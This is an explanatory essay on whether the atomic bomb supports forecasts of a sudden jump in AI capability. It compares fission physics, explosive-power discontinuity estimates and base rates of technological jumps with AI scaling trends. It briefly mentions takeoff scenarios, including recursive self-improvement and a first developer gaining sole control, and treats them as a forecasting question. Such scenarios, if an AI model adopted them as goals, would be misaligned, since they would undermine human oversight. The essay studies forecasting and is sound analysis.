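# Nuclear weapons as an analogy in arguments about sudden AI capability gains

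## The bomb, AI takeoff and what an analogy must show

The atomic bomb is a common example in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve. At the start of 1938 nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split, and by August 1945 two bombs had destroyed two cities. Writers who expect AI to go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it cite this history as proof that a technology can advance suddenly. Their critics answer that the bomb was unusual, and that what made it sudden has no counterpart in AI.

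People also compare AI with nuclear weapons for many other purposes. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over about fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Scholars have mostly drawn on nuclear history for lessons about treaties, inspections and safety rules. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and found that they use several different analogies. Some concern arms races, others the regulation of power plants, and others the scientists who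 gave early warnings.

The dispute about speed is narrower, and concerns whether the things that made the bomb sudden are also present in AI. To follow it, readers need a little nuclear history, some physics and a few terms from the AI debate.

### From fission to the bomb

The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* gives the main dates. The German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. President Roosevelt approved production of a bomb in January 1942, after a National Academy of Sciences report found one feasible. On 2 December 1942 a team under Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a "pile" of uranium and graphite under the stands of a Chicago sports field. The first test explosion, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki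 on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its first device on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Trinity.

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of the right kind, the nucleus breaks into two smaller ones and releases energy and one or more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. Fissile material can sustain a fast-growing chain reaction. The two most important fissile materials, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so anyone who wants a uranium bomb must first concentrate it.

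Many neutrons never split an atom, because they escape through the surface of the lump or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary* defines a chain reaction as self-sustaining when the neutrons released in a given time at least equal the neutrons lost in these ways. Quantity matters because a bigger lump of the same shape has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The National Academies' *Appendix G* (2016) defines the critical mass as the smallest mass that will keep a chain reaction going at a constant level.

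Physicists express the same idea with the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Criticality is the point at which k equals 1. Fermi's pile went slightly past that point, under control. A bomb has to go well past it before the explosion scatters the material. The Hiroshima bomb did so by bringing two pieces of enriched uranium together very quickly, and the Nagasaki bomb did so by squeezing a sphere of plutonium.

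### Takeoff, discontinuity and self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post, retells much of the long online debate over which to expect. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that an AI revolution would unfold gradually, like the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought it might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI safe, later took over the gradualist side and made its claim measurable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

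World output doubles about every 25 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change on record. He also gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. The speed matters in practice because it determines how much warning people get. A slow takeoff would give them time to test systems somewhat below human level and involve governments, whereas a fast one might leave whoever owned the first human-level system in sole control of what followed.

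A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived early. Writers often confuse it with a fast takeoff. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. Today it reaches 800. It has made a hundred years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of a hundred years or more "large". By this measure, the bomb's jump in explosive power was a discontinuity of thousands of years.

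Whether a development counts as a sudden jump depends on what one measures. The number of atomic bombs in the world went from zero to one in July 1945, which is naively an infinite jump, but the same is true of any brand of scooter on its first day of production. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases for that reason (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability). A measure can also rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly. To convey Yudkowsky's view, Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 upends society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but that would matter little to people living through the second.

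The last term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, describes it as the point at which AI itself trains each successive model, and reports that experts in Silicon Valley expect it to bring an extraordinary takeoff within a couple of years. Self-improvement could produce a fast takeoff without any discontinuity. As AI Impacts observes, each step would come only a little faster than the one before, but if the pace built up soon enough, the result would look much like a jump. Christiano accepts that there is a feedback loop but doesn't expect a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Christiano's prediction that AI will be "merely very powerful" before it is incredibly powerful, probably with years in between.

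### What an argument from analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out philosophers' standard form for an argument by analogy. A source case and a target case are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target also has that feature, or a similar one. In the dispute about takeoff speed, the bomb is the source, AI is the target, and suddenness is the further feature.

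Resemblance alone does little to support a conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets circle the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. In an example from Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer from this anything about where congruent lines lie.

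These arguments lack a reason why the shared feature produced the result. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, made such a reason a formal requirement. In the source case, the shared features must be causally related to the feature one wants to transfer, and no essential part of the causal story may be known to be missing from the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the demand for causes a little too strict and cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed, without a causal theory, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. Franklin called for an experiment in his next sentence, but nobody can run a trial AI takeoff, so an argument from the bomb has to rely more on causes than Franklin's did.

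Much of the comparison between AI and the bomb fails this test. Governments raced for the bomb and now race for AI, and eminent scientists have warned about both, but neither fact bears on whether AI capabilities will jump, because neither rivalry nor alarm made uranium release more energy than TNT. Some popular objections to the analogy also fail, such as the objection that a bomb is metal and an AI system is software. That difference does not matter in itself. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A good objection has to show that whatever connected cause to sudden effect in the bomb does not connect them in AI.

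### Three strengths of use

The more an author wants to conclude from an analogy, the more closely the two cases must resemble each other. An existence proof requires the least resemblance. It shows only that jumps can happen, and a single good case is enough to refute the claim that technology always advances in small steps. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an argument can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously without making it probable to any stated degree.

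A base rate measures how often jumps happen, so one case cannot establish it. The count must also include technologies that improved gradually. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused clear jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they offer the figure only as a loose upper bound. The bomb is one case in such a count, and its fame is no reason to give it more weight.

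Using the bomb as a model means claiming that AI works the same way, so that someone who understood the bomb could predict whether AI has a threshold and how little might change just before it. The argument must then meet all of Hesse's conditions, and it can fail if a single part of the mechanism is missing. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy in governance research because it can supply concepts, cautionary tales and bold ideas even where the two technologies differ greatly. That seems right for governance, where it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The defence doesn't extend to forecasts, because a forecast based on the bomb is only as good as the similarity it relies on.

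The same analogy can serve as an existence proof, a base rate or a model. In a passage making fun of debaters who trade convenient comparisons, Astral Codex Ten has one of them argue that "nuclear bombs went from impossible to city-killing in a single day". The line works as an existence proof, because Hiroshima shows that an invention can arrive with enormous force. It doesn't establish a base rate. The debater is replying to an opponent who has just cited the computer, which took decades of piecemeal work to become useful, and two examples are too few to show how often sudden jumps happen. As a model, the line implies that AI will change very little until the day it works, and a reader can fairly ask what in AI corresponds to critical mass.

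The line is also historically imprecise. The National Academy of Sciences had judged a bomb feasible more than three years before 15 July 1945, and Fermi's pile had already run, so a bomb was not "impossible" on that date. Only the effect on a city appeared in a day. The bomb can still serve as an existence proof, but it does not support a model that puts the whole development into one day.

### Five precedents in one weapon

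"The bomb" also stands for more than one fact. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against a particular slip. Yudkowsky's comparison, as Grace reads it, concerns a single pile of uranium, which does little as people add material and then, past the critical mass, reacts faster than they can. Readers half remember this as a claim about the arrival of nuclear weapons in the history of explosives, which was also abrupt, but for reasons that have little to do with how one pile behaves. Evidence about the pile is therefore not evidence about the arrival of the weapon, and the same care applies to the other things that writers on AI take from the story. Five precedents recur:

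- The leap in explosive power took the best explosive from less than twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, in 1940 to thousands of times its strength in 1945.
- The runaway pile is a heap of uranium and graphite that, in the telling of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, is merely warm below a threshold and grows ever more radioactive above it.
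- Yudkowsky also treats the bomb as a prototype without useful weaker versions, since no "slightly worse nuke" came before it as a warning.
- The surprised experts are the physicists of the 1930s, for whom the discovery of fission was, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, wholly unexpected.
- The favoured first owner is the United States, whose brief nuclear monopoly, the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports, is among the precedents that experts and officials invoke when they discuss an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field.

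## How large the jump in explosive power was, and how rare

The jump in explosive power is the easiest of these precedents to check, because researchers have quantified it. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of mass of the explosive. One kilogram of an explosive with a factor of 1.5 matches 1.5 kilograms of TNT.

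### Seven thousand years in one step

Before 1945 the factor rose very slowly. AI Impacts starts with gunpowder, around the year 800, at about 0.5. The strongest explosive it found before the bomb was hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85 in 1942. It skipped many improvements in between, after checking that none of them beat hexanitrobenzene. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, weighed about 4,600 kilograms and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. AI Impacts gives it a factor of 4,500.

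Turning the jump into years takes an assumption about the earlier trend. AI Impacts assumes exponential growth, in which the factor rises by the same percentage every year. Between 800 and 1942 it rose 3.7 times, which is a little under two doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years. From hexanitrobenzene to Fat Man it rose about 2,430 times, which is a little over eleven doublings. At 605 years each, those would have taken about 6,800 years. Subtracting the three years that really passed between 1942 and 1945 hardly changes the result:

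ln(4,500 / 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142] − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds this to seven thousand. On the old trend, explosives would have reached Fat Man's strength around the year 8750.

Two of the study's simplifications do not undermine its result. First, it calls Fat Man the first nuclear weapon, although the Trinity device and the Hiroshima bomb came before it. Using the Hiroshima bomb instead would lower the result by at most 250 years. Second, the study divides Fat Man's energy by the mass of the whole bomb, while its older figures count only the mass of the explosive, which understates the jump. Grand Slam, the heaviest conventional bomb of the war, weighed nearly ten tonnes and exploded with the energy of 6.5 tons of TNT, or 0.66 times the energy of TNT per unit of mass. When the whole bomb is counted in both cases, Fat Man released almost 7,000 times as much energy per unit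 of mass as Grand Slam.

The assumed trend matters far more. AI Impacts reports that a linear trend, or an exponential one that ignores gunpowder, still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years of progress. A straight line through the same two endpoints gives about 3.8 million years, because explosives had been gaining only about a thousandth of a unit a year. The figure of 7,000 years therefore depends heavily on the trend chosen, but the jump is large under all of them.

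### The same bomb in dollars

The jump disappears if explosives are measured by cost-effectiveness instead of energy per kilogram. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, questions the relevance of energy per kilogram when the aim is to blow things up cheaply. There is also a theoretical reason to look at cost. Suppose every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, and people take up each one as soon as it is worth doing. A new technology could then be suddenly very powerful only if it was also very expensive, so cost-effectiveness would never jump.

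Early atomic bombs cost more than conventional explosives of the same power. Each additional bomb cost about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars, for an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, which is about $16,800 per ton. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises this to $111,000 per ton, according to AI Impacts, which divides $20 billion among the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. In the same 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and enough ammonium nitrate to match a ton of TNT cost about $5,600.

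These are poor data, as AI Impacts admits. The $25 million figure comes from the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who gave it when an admiral asked him just before take-off whether he knew what the bomb had cost. The TNT price comes from US budget papers of around 1920 and covers only the explosive, while the atomic figure covers a finished weapon, so TNT looks relatively cheaper than it was. Without a long series of prices, AI Impacts could not calculate a discontinuity in cost. It concludes only that a surprising gain on this measure seems unlikely.

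Similar costs also do not show that steadily falling prices explain the bomb, an explanation Grace considers and rejects. Nobody in the 1930s decided to wait until nuclear weapons were cheaper. Physicists generally thought them impossible until a few years before 1945, and once the US government took the idea seriously, it was willing to spend a significant share of national income on them.

Cost per ton also leaves out the aircraft and crews. An atomic bomb needs one plane, whereas the same explosion in small bombs needs a great many, and the planes and crews cost much more than the bombs they carry. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post by Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong, uses cost per person killed, which is closer to what the air forces were doing. One estimate puts wartime firebombing at very roughly $10,000 per death, and Christiano assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic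 bomb. Two bombs would then match some $2 billion of firebombing, about what the whole Manhattan Project had cost at the time. Christiano thinks atomic bombing was ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred weapons. On that measure, the bomb's advantage grew very fast, but over about five years rather than in a single step.

Some readers regard this exercise as a mistake. Korzekwa (2022) argued in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that new technologies are hardly ever of much practical use when they first appear. A LessWrong commenter replied that people who want to explain away the bomb's discontinuity had found a measure, explosive yield per dollar, on which it disappears. The commenter thought the important fact about the bomb was that it was possible at all, which nobody could have learned by extrapolating from the performance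 of older explosives.

The charge that AI Impacts picked a convenient measure seems unfair, because it puts the 7,000 years at the top of its page and had a reason to look at costs. But the commenter is right that the cost figure doesn't show that in 1944 no government could, at any price, buy the power to destroy a city with one aircraft and one bomb. Every invention makes something possible for the first time, so someone who uses "possible at all" as a measure has to say what became possible and why it matters more than what other inventions made possible.

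### What one would measure in AI

Energy per kilogram is a property of the device, regardless of how it is used. Its nearest counterpart in AI is probably a technical score such as perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Cost per ton corresponds to the price of getting work done by AI instead of by a person. "Possible at all" corresponds to a threshold, such as the first AI system that can do AI research without human help.

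Another commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares rating bombs by cost per ton to rating AGI by operations per second, and would instead measure the time it takes to destroy each target. The equivalent measure for AI is the time a system needs to achieve its goals. This seems closer to what people fear from a fast takeoff than perplexity or price, but it is much harder to plot over a century.

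People have already disagreed about whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a discontinuity, because they used different measures. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while Microsoft's largest model, released a few months earlier, had 17 billion. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity. One commenter objected that OpenAI had followed a known scaling law, and that by perplexity GPT-3 was close to a perfect example of continuous progress. Another answered that a model can be exactly on trend in perplexity and still jump in reasoning or in writing code. Both commenters can be right, but someone who expects takeoff to begin when AI can automate research has little reason to be reassured by a smooth perplexity curve.

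A harsher critic in the same discussion thinks the distinction between continuous and discontinuous is almost useless, because coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve and that didn't help people who weren't watching it. The critic would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and the decisions they had to make, and gives the example of whether improvements in large ships were continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. This is a fair complaint about what smooth trends can tell governments, but the critic's test doesn't help us count how often large jumps happen, because almost anything is sudden for somebody.

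The size of a jump measured in years depends on how fast the field was already improving. Another commenter under Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, a 10,000-fold jump in spending. The computing power used for AI was growing so quickly that this jump would have amounted to slightly less than four years of progress. By the same arithmetic, the bomb's 2,430-fold improvement would be worth a little over three years in AI. Both figures fall below the ten-year minimum for the discontinuities AI Impacts records. A large part of why the bomb's jump equals so many years of progress is that explosives had barely improved for a millennium. A fast-moving field could change enormously without registering a discontinuity.

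### The bomb among other jumps

AI Impacts searched 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 equaled at least a century. Many of the jumps came from sparse or noisy data, where the earlier trend was too unclear to show whether a new record departed from it. A researcher therefore also judged each jump by eye and called it robust if it clearly broke with an established trend. Only 14 of the jumps of a century or more were robust, and ten events produced them. The table lists these events with AI Impacts' figures, ordered by the years of progress each represents.

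| Event | Measure | Multiple of previous record | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 4.8 | 8,500 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosion per unit of mass | 2,430 | 6,800 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 32 | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 78 | 1,300 |
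| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 35 | 500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 5 to 6 | 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 4 | 350 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 2.5 | 230 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 2.7 | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 1.9 | 130 |

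Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the bomb's jump is the second largest on the list, behind the Pyramid of Djoser. The pyramid was almost five times as tall as anything built before it, but builders had taken seven thousand years to get from five metres to thirteen, so even that modest multiple represents a very long time. Measured as a multiple of the previous record, the bomb's jump is more than thirty times as large as any other on the list.

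Most of the other events changed the world far less than the bomb did, but anyone who cites ten precedents for a sudden leap in AI is counting them too. One is the George Washington Bridge, which is listed for its length. Another is the *Great Eastern*, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes as "a freakishly large ship" that never filled its holds and lost money for years. The ship's place on the list also depends on the assumed curve. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extrapolating that acceleration reduces the ship's jump from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

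Some of the other jumps may be better guides to AI than the bomb is. Early aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic, so their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record. They got steadily faster anyway, and when they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop in 1919, the record jumped to reflect years of gradual improvement. Grace finds much the same pattern in the intercontinental missile, and points out that somebody tracking rockets could have predicted the jump. An AI system that can do most of a job but not all of it might be in a similar position. If so, gradual improvement would produce a jump without any new physics, and people tracking the right trend would have plenty of warning.

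Grace also found that jumps cluster in measures that are good to have but are not the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the three trends that came close to measuring overall value jumped, but three is a very small sample and such trends are hard to measure. The bomb fits the pattern because it brought a jump in energy per kilogram but no visible jump in energy per dollar.

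Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. After Fat Man, explosives improved much faster than their earlier rate of one doubling every 605 years. By the early 1960s the best thermonuclear weapons had factors of about five million, a further thousandfold gain. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

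Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that the 2008 rating stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the competition it entered, which had a short record. Both series end before today's large language models, so they are weak evidence about future AI progress.

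### From a count to a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This does not imply a one in three chance for AI, because of how AI Impacts found its cases. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offering a bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the bounty was between $50 and $500 for a strong example. The researchers chose which suggestions to pursue partly by what data they could find, and about fifty remain unexamined. They say the result is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

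A result like AI Impacts' 32 percent is compatible with jumps being quite rare if people remember jumps and so nominate the technologies that had them more often. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 technologies have jumped, and that people nominate half of those 50 but only one in twenty of the other 950. The researchers would receive 25 technologies that jumped and about 47 that didn't, so they would find jumps in about 35 percent of their sample even though the true rate is 5 percent.

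Unlike selection, some other sources of error make jumps look rarer than they are. AI Impacts studied some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. An earlier AI Impacts page called even ten-year jumps rare, based on about five verified cases. Grace came to think they were more common after more systematic methods found many that nobody had been looking for.

The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, which would give AI about a one percent chance of such a jump in a decade. These jumps also accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. That share seems a better guide to takeoff than the yearly rate, because takeoff is a particular stretch of progress, however many years it takes. If AI makes as much progress in ten years as another technology makes in five hundred, a rate per calendar year will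 badly understate the chance of a jump. But both figures come from the same skewed sample, so 14 percent is probably too high.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies, from candle-making to spaceflight, from Wikipedia's page on the history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had a "big" jump. Even if the list were a perfect random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent because of sampling error.

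Sempere's standard for a "big" jump is looser than AI Impacts' standard for a "large and robust" one. Sempere guesses that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' tests, which leaves four technologies in 50, or roughly 10 percent after rounding up. The jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later, so a technology that is going to jump has about a one percent chance of doing so each year. For AI, Sempere raises the 10 percent to 30 percent and says the adjustment follows no principled method.

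One of the AI Impacts researchers checked the guess against the eight cases that both projects had covered. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of them, all large and robust. That is close to Sempere's one in three, but eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. The researcher also worried that some entries, such as robotics, are whole fields containing many technologies, and that a broad enough field will contain a jump somewhere. Sempere divided the list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 percent of each group, which counts against the worry.

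The individual verdicts are easier to dispute. Sempere counts the transistor as a probable big jump because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible. A critic pointed to data showing that computations per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. Sempere, meanwhile, complains that AI Impacts' standard of robustness is too strict, since it excludes even the fall in book prices after the printing press.

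A further objection applies to both projects. They count a jump at any time in a technology's history, while the argument about takeoff depends on one around the point where AI reaches human level. Someone could consistently accept Sempere's 24 percent and give only a 5 percent chance to a jump near human level. The same critic adds that a heavily funded field, where thousands of people are already looking for improvements, has fewer large ones left to find. A jump big enough to count in these surveys might also be far smaller than the one that writers on takeoff have in mind.

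Together, these samples seem to support a prior of a few percent to about 15 percent for a large, clear jump in AI around human level, before anyone considers how AI works. The bomb barely affects that range. Removing explosives from AI Impacts' trends lowers the share with a large, robust jump from 32 percent to 30, and removing nuclear technology from Sempere's list lowers the share of big jumps from 24 percent to 22. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff and challenges opponents to name other examples like the bomb. He calls the case for a nuclear discontinuity "much stronger than any other technology", because physics leaves a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Whether the bomb should raise anyone's estimate for AI by more than two percentage points depends on whether AI has a similar gap.

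## A discovered physical law against accumulated engineering

The usual argument that AI has no such gap comes largely from two posts that Grace wrote in early 2015. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The bomb was a jump because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between.
2. Weak first versions of the bomb were not practical.
3. AI has no comparable gap.
4. So the bomb gives little reason to expect a jump in AI.

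Grace argues at some length for the two claims about the bomb but gives only one sentence to the claim about AI, on which the conclusion depends. Grace writes that the move from chemical to nuclear reactions "has no obvious analog in AI".

### The gap in energy

The energy gap figures come from a table that Grace adapted from Wikipedia in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015). Some of its entries follow.

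| Material | Energy stored (megajoules per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 3 |
| TNT | 4.6 |
| Coal | 24 |
| Petrol | 44.4 |
| Compressed hydrogen | 142 |
| Tritium (radioactive decay) | 583,529 |
| Uranium (fission in a breeder reactor) | 80,620,000 |

TNT stores less energy than coal or petrol, but it makes a better explosive because it releases its energy almost at once and needs no air. Chemists looking for stronger explosives had limited room for improvement, since hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in the table, holds only about thirty times as much energy as TNT. The next source above hydrogen holds about 4,000 times as much energy as hydrogen does, and uranium holds about 17.5 million times as much as TNT. Grace puts the typical ratio of nuclear to chemical energy at about a hundred thousand, which looks too low for uranium given these figures. Grace tentatively suggests that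 the gap exists because chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force, while nuclear reactions draw on the strong force, which holds the nucleus together.

A large jump in the energy available doesn't guarantee a large jump in the performance of what people build. Grace gives the example of jet-propelled cars. Jet engines can drive cars much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat piston cars were only a little faster, and later ones kept improving. Perhaps people adopt a new method as soon as it works at all, before it works well. The first nuclear weapon might likewise have used its fuel so inefficiently that it exploded like a weak chemical bomb. Even Fat Man fell far short of the theoretical maximum, releasing only about one part in 4,000 of the energy that uranium weighing as much as the whole bomb would release if all of it split.

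### Why no feeble bomb came first

According to Grace, critical mass ruled out a weak nuclear bomb. A nuclear weapon that is weaker for its weight wastes more of its neutrons, and if it wastes too many, the chain reaction never gets going. Humanity could have known about fission for centuries and spent a little on weapons every year, and the first nuclear weapon would still have been powerful rather than slightly better than TNT.

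Seven weeks earlier, Grace had thought that critical mass explained very little. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before Trinity. If nuclear weapons had started at the level of TNT and improved steadily over that period, each year would still have brought around a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

The two posts can be reconciled, because a seven-year climb looks almost the same as a single step on a graph that covers a millennium, and the energy gap is enough to explain either. The difference would have mattered a great deal to people at the time, since several years of weak and then middling nuclear weapons would have given them a long warning. Anyone who cites the bomb to show that AI could arrive without warning therefore needs a counterpart to critical mass as well as to the energy gap.

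A commenter under the February post objected that nuclear weapons can be almost as small as one likes. The Davy Crockett, an American battlefield weapon, had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, not much more than the biggest conventional bomb of the Second World War. Another commenter replied that Grace must have meant energy per unit of weight, and that the Davy Crockett is much more like other nuclear weapons on that measure. The arithmetic supports this, since the projectile weighed about 35 kilograms and so released nearly 300 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. If the first nuclear weapon had only matched that ratio, it would still have been a jump of about 4,400 years of progress, on the same trend that gives 6,800 years for Fat Man.

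The reply left open whether a weak weapon would have been much easier for the United States to make in 1945. If it would have cost as much as a strong one, nobody would have built it, just as if it were impossible. The objector suspected something similar, guessing that no weak weapon preceded Trinity because uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce and because of the military's needs. So the claim about weak versions seems right only if it means that they weren't worth building, not that physics forbids them.

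### Looking for a gap in AI

A counterpart in AI would be a design change that multiplies a system's ability, with no intermediate designs that give intermediate results. The most discussed candidate is a core of generality, a supposed single ingredient of intelligence that, once found, brings competence in many fields at once. One reader of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano compared Yudkowsky's view to a locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at one kilometre an hour, and when they fit the part it accelerates to a hundred, with no stage in between at which it runs at twenty. Another reader replied that real steam engines did have such stages. Savery's and Newcomen's early engines pumped water inefficiently, and it was a long time before an engine could move its own weight.

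AI Impacts lists reasons to think that intelligence might be simple enough to discover in a step or two. Evolution arrived at it fairly quickly, and the mental moves that Go requires may be most of what other intellectual work requires. The AI Impacts researchers find this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps. They add that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, may already be that simple discovery. If so, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would ordinarily bring gradual progress. Christiano took a similar view of GPT-3. He doubted that it lacked any core of generality and expected AI to improve smoothly from there to human level.

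People who believe in a core of general reasoning usually point to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build spacecraft. On this view, evolution improved brains in small steps for a very long time and then produced general reasoning by chance, so AI researchers might come across it by chance too.

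AI Impacts doubts that the evolutionary record shows a jump in the abilities that natural selection favoured. Selection favoured short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans were so far ahead of earlier hominids by that measure. Breeding apes for scientific ability could probably have produced chimpanzee-sized brains that did science badly. AI developers do aim at the abilities they want, so they are likely to build mediocre versions first. Humans may also owe most of their advantage to groups, since language lets people keep what others have worked out and no single person could build a spacecraft from scratch.

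The point about groups doesn't entirely remove the threshold, because a small change in brains that made it possible to accumulate knowledge would still have had enormous effects. But language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start, so if culture was the threshold, AI seems to have crossed it already.

Some versions of the ape argument rest on brain size alone. If tripling a brain turns a chimpanzee into a human, then tripling the compute behind an AI system should sometimes do something comparable. Developers have already made much larger increases than that. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts the difference in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at a hundredfold. GPT-4 was plainly better, but the gap between the two models was much smaller than the one between a chimpanzee and a person. AI Impacts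 makes an economic argument for the same conclusion. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it, because it would be the cheapest way to improve their systems.

Performance also improves smoothly with compute, which counts against a gap. *AI Safety 101*, an online textbook, names three main variables that govern what today's models can do: compute, data and the number of parameters. As developers increase all three, a model's errors in predicting text shrink by a roughly constant percentage for each tenfold increase in compute. Nobody has found a gap in this trend like the one between hydrogen and tritium.

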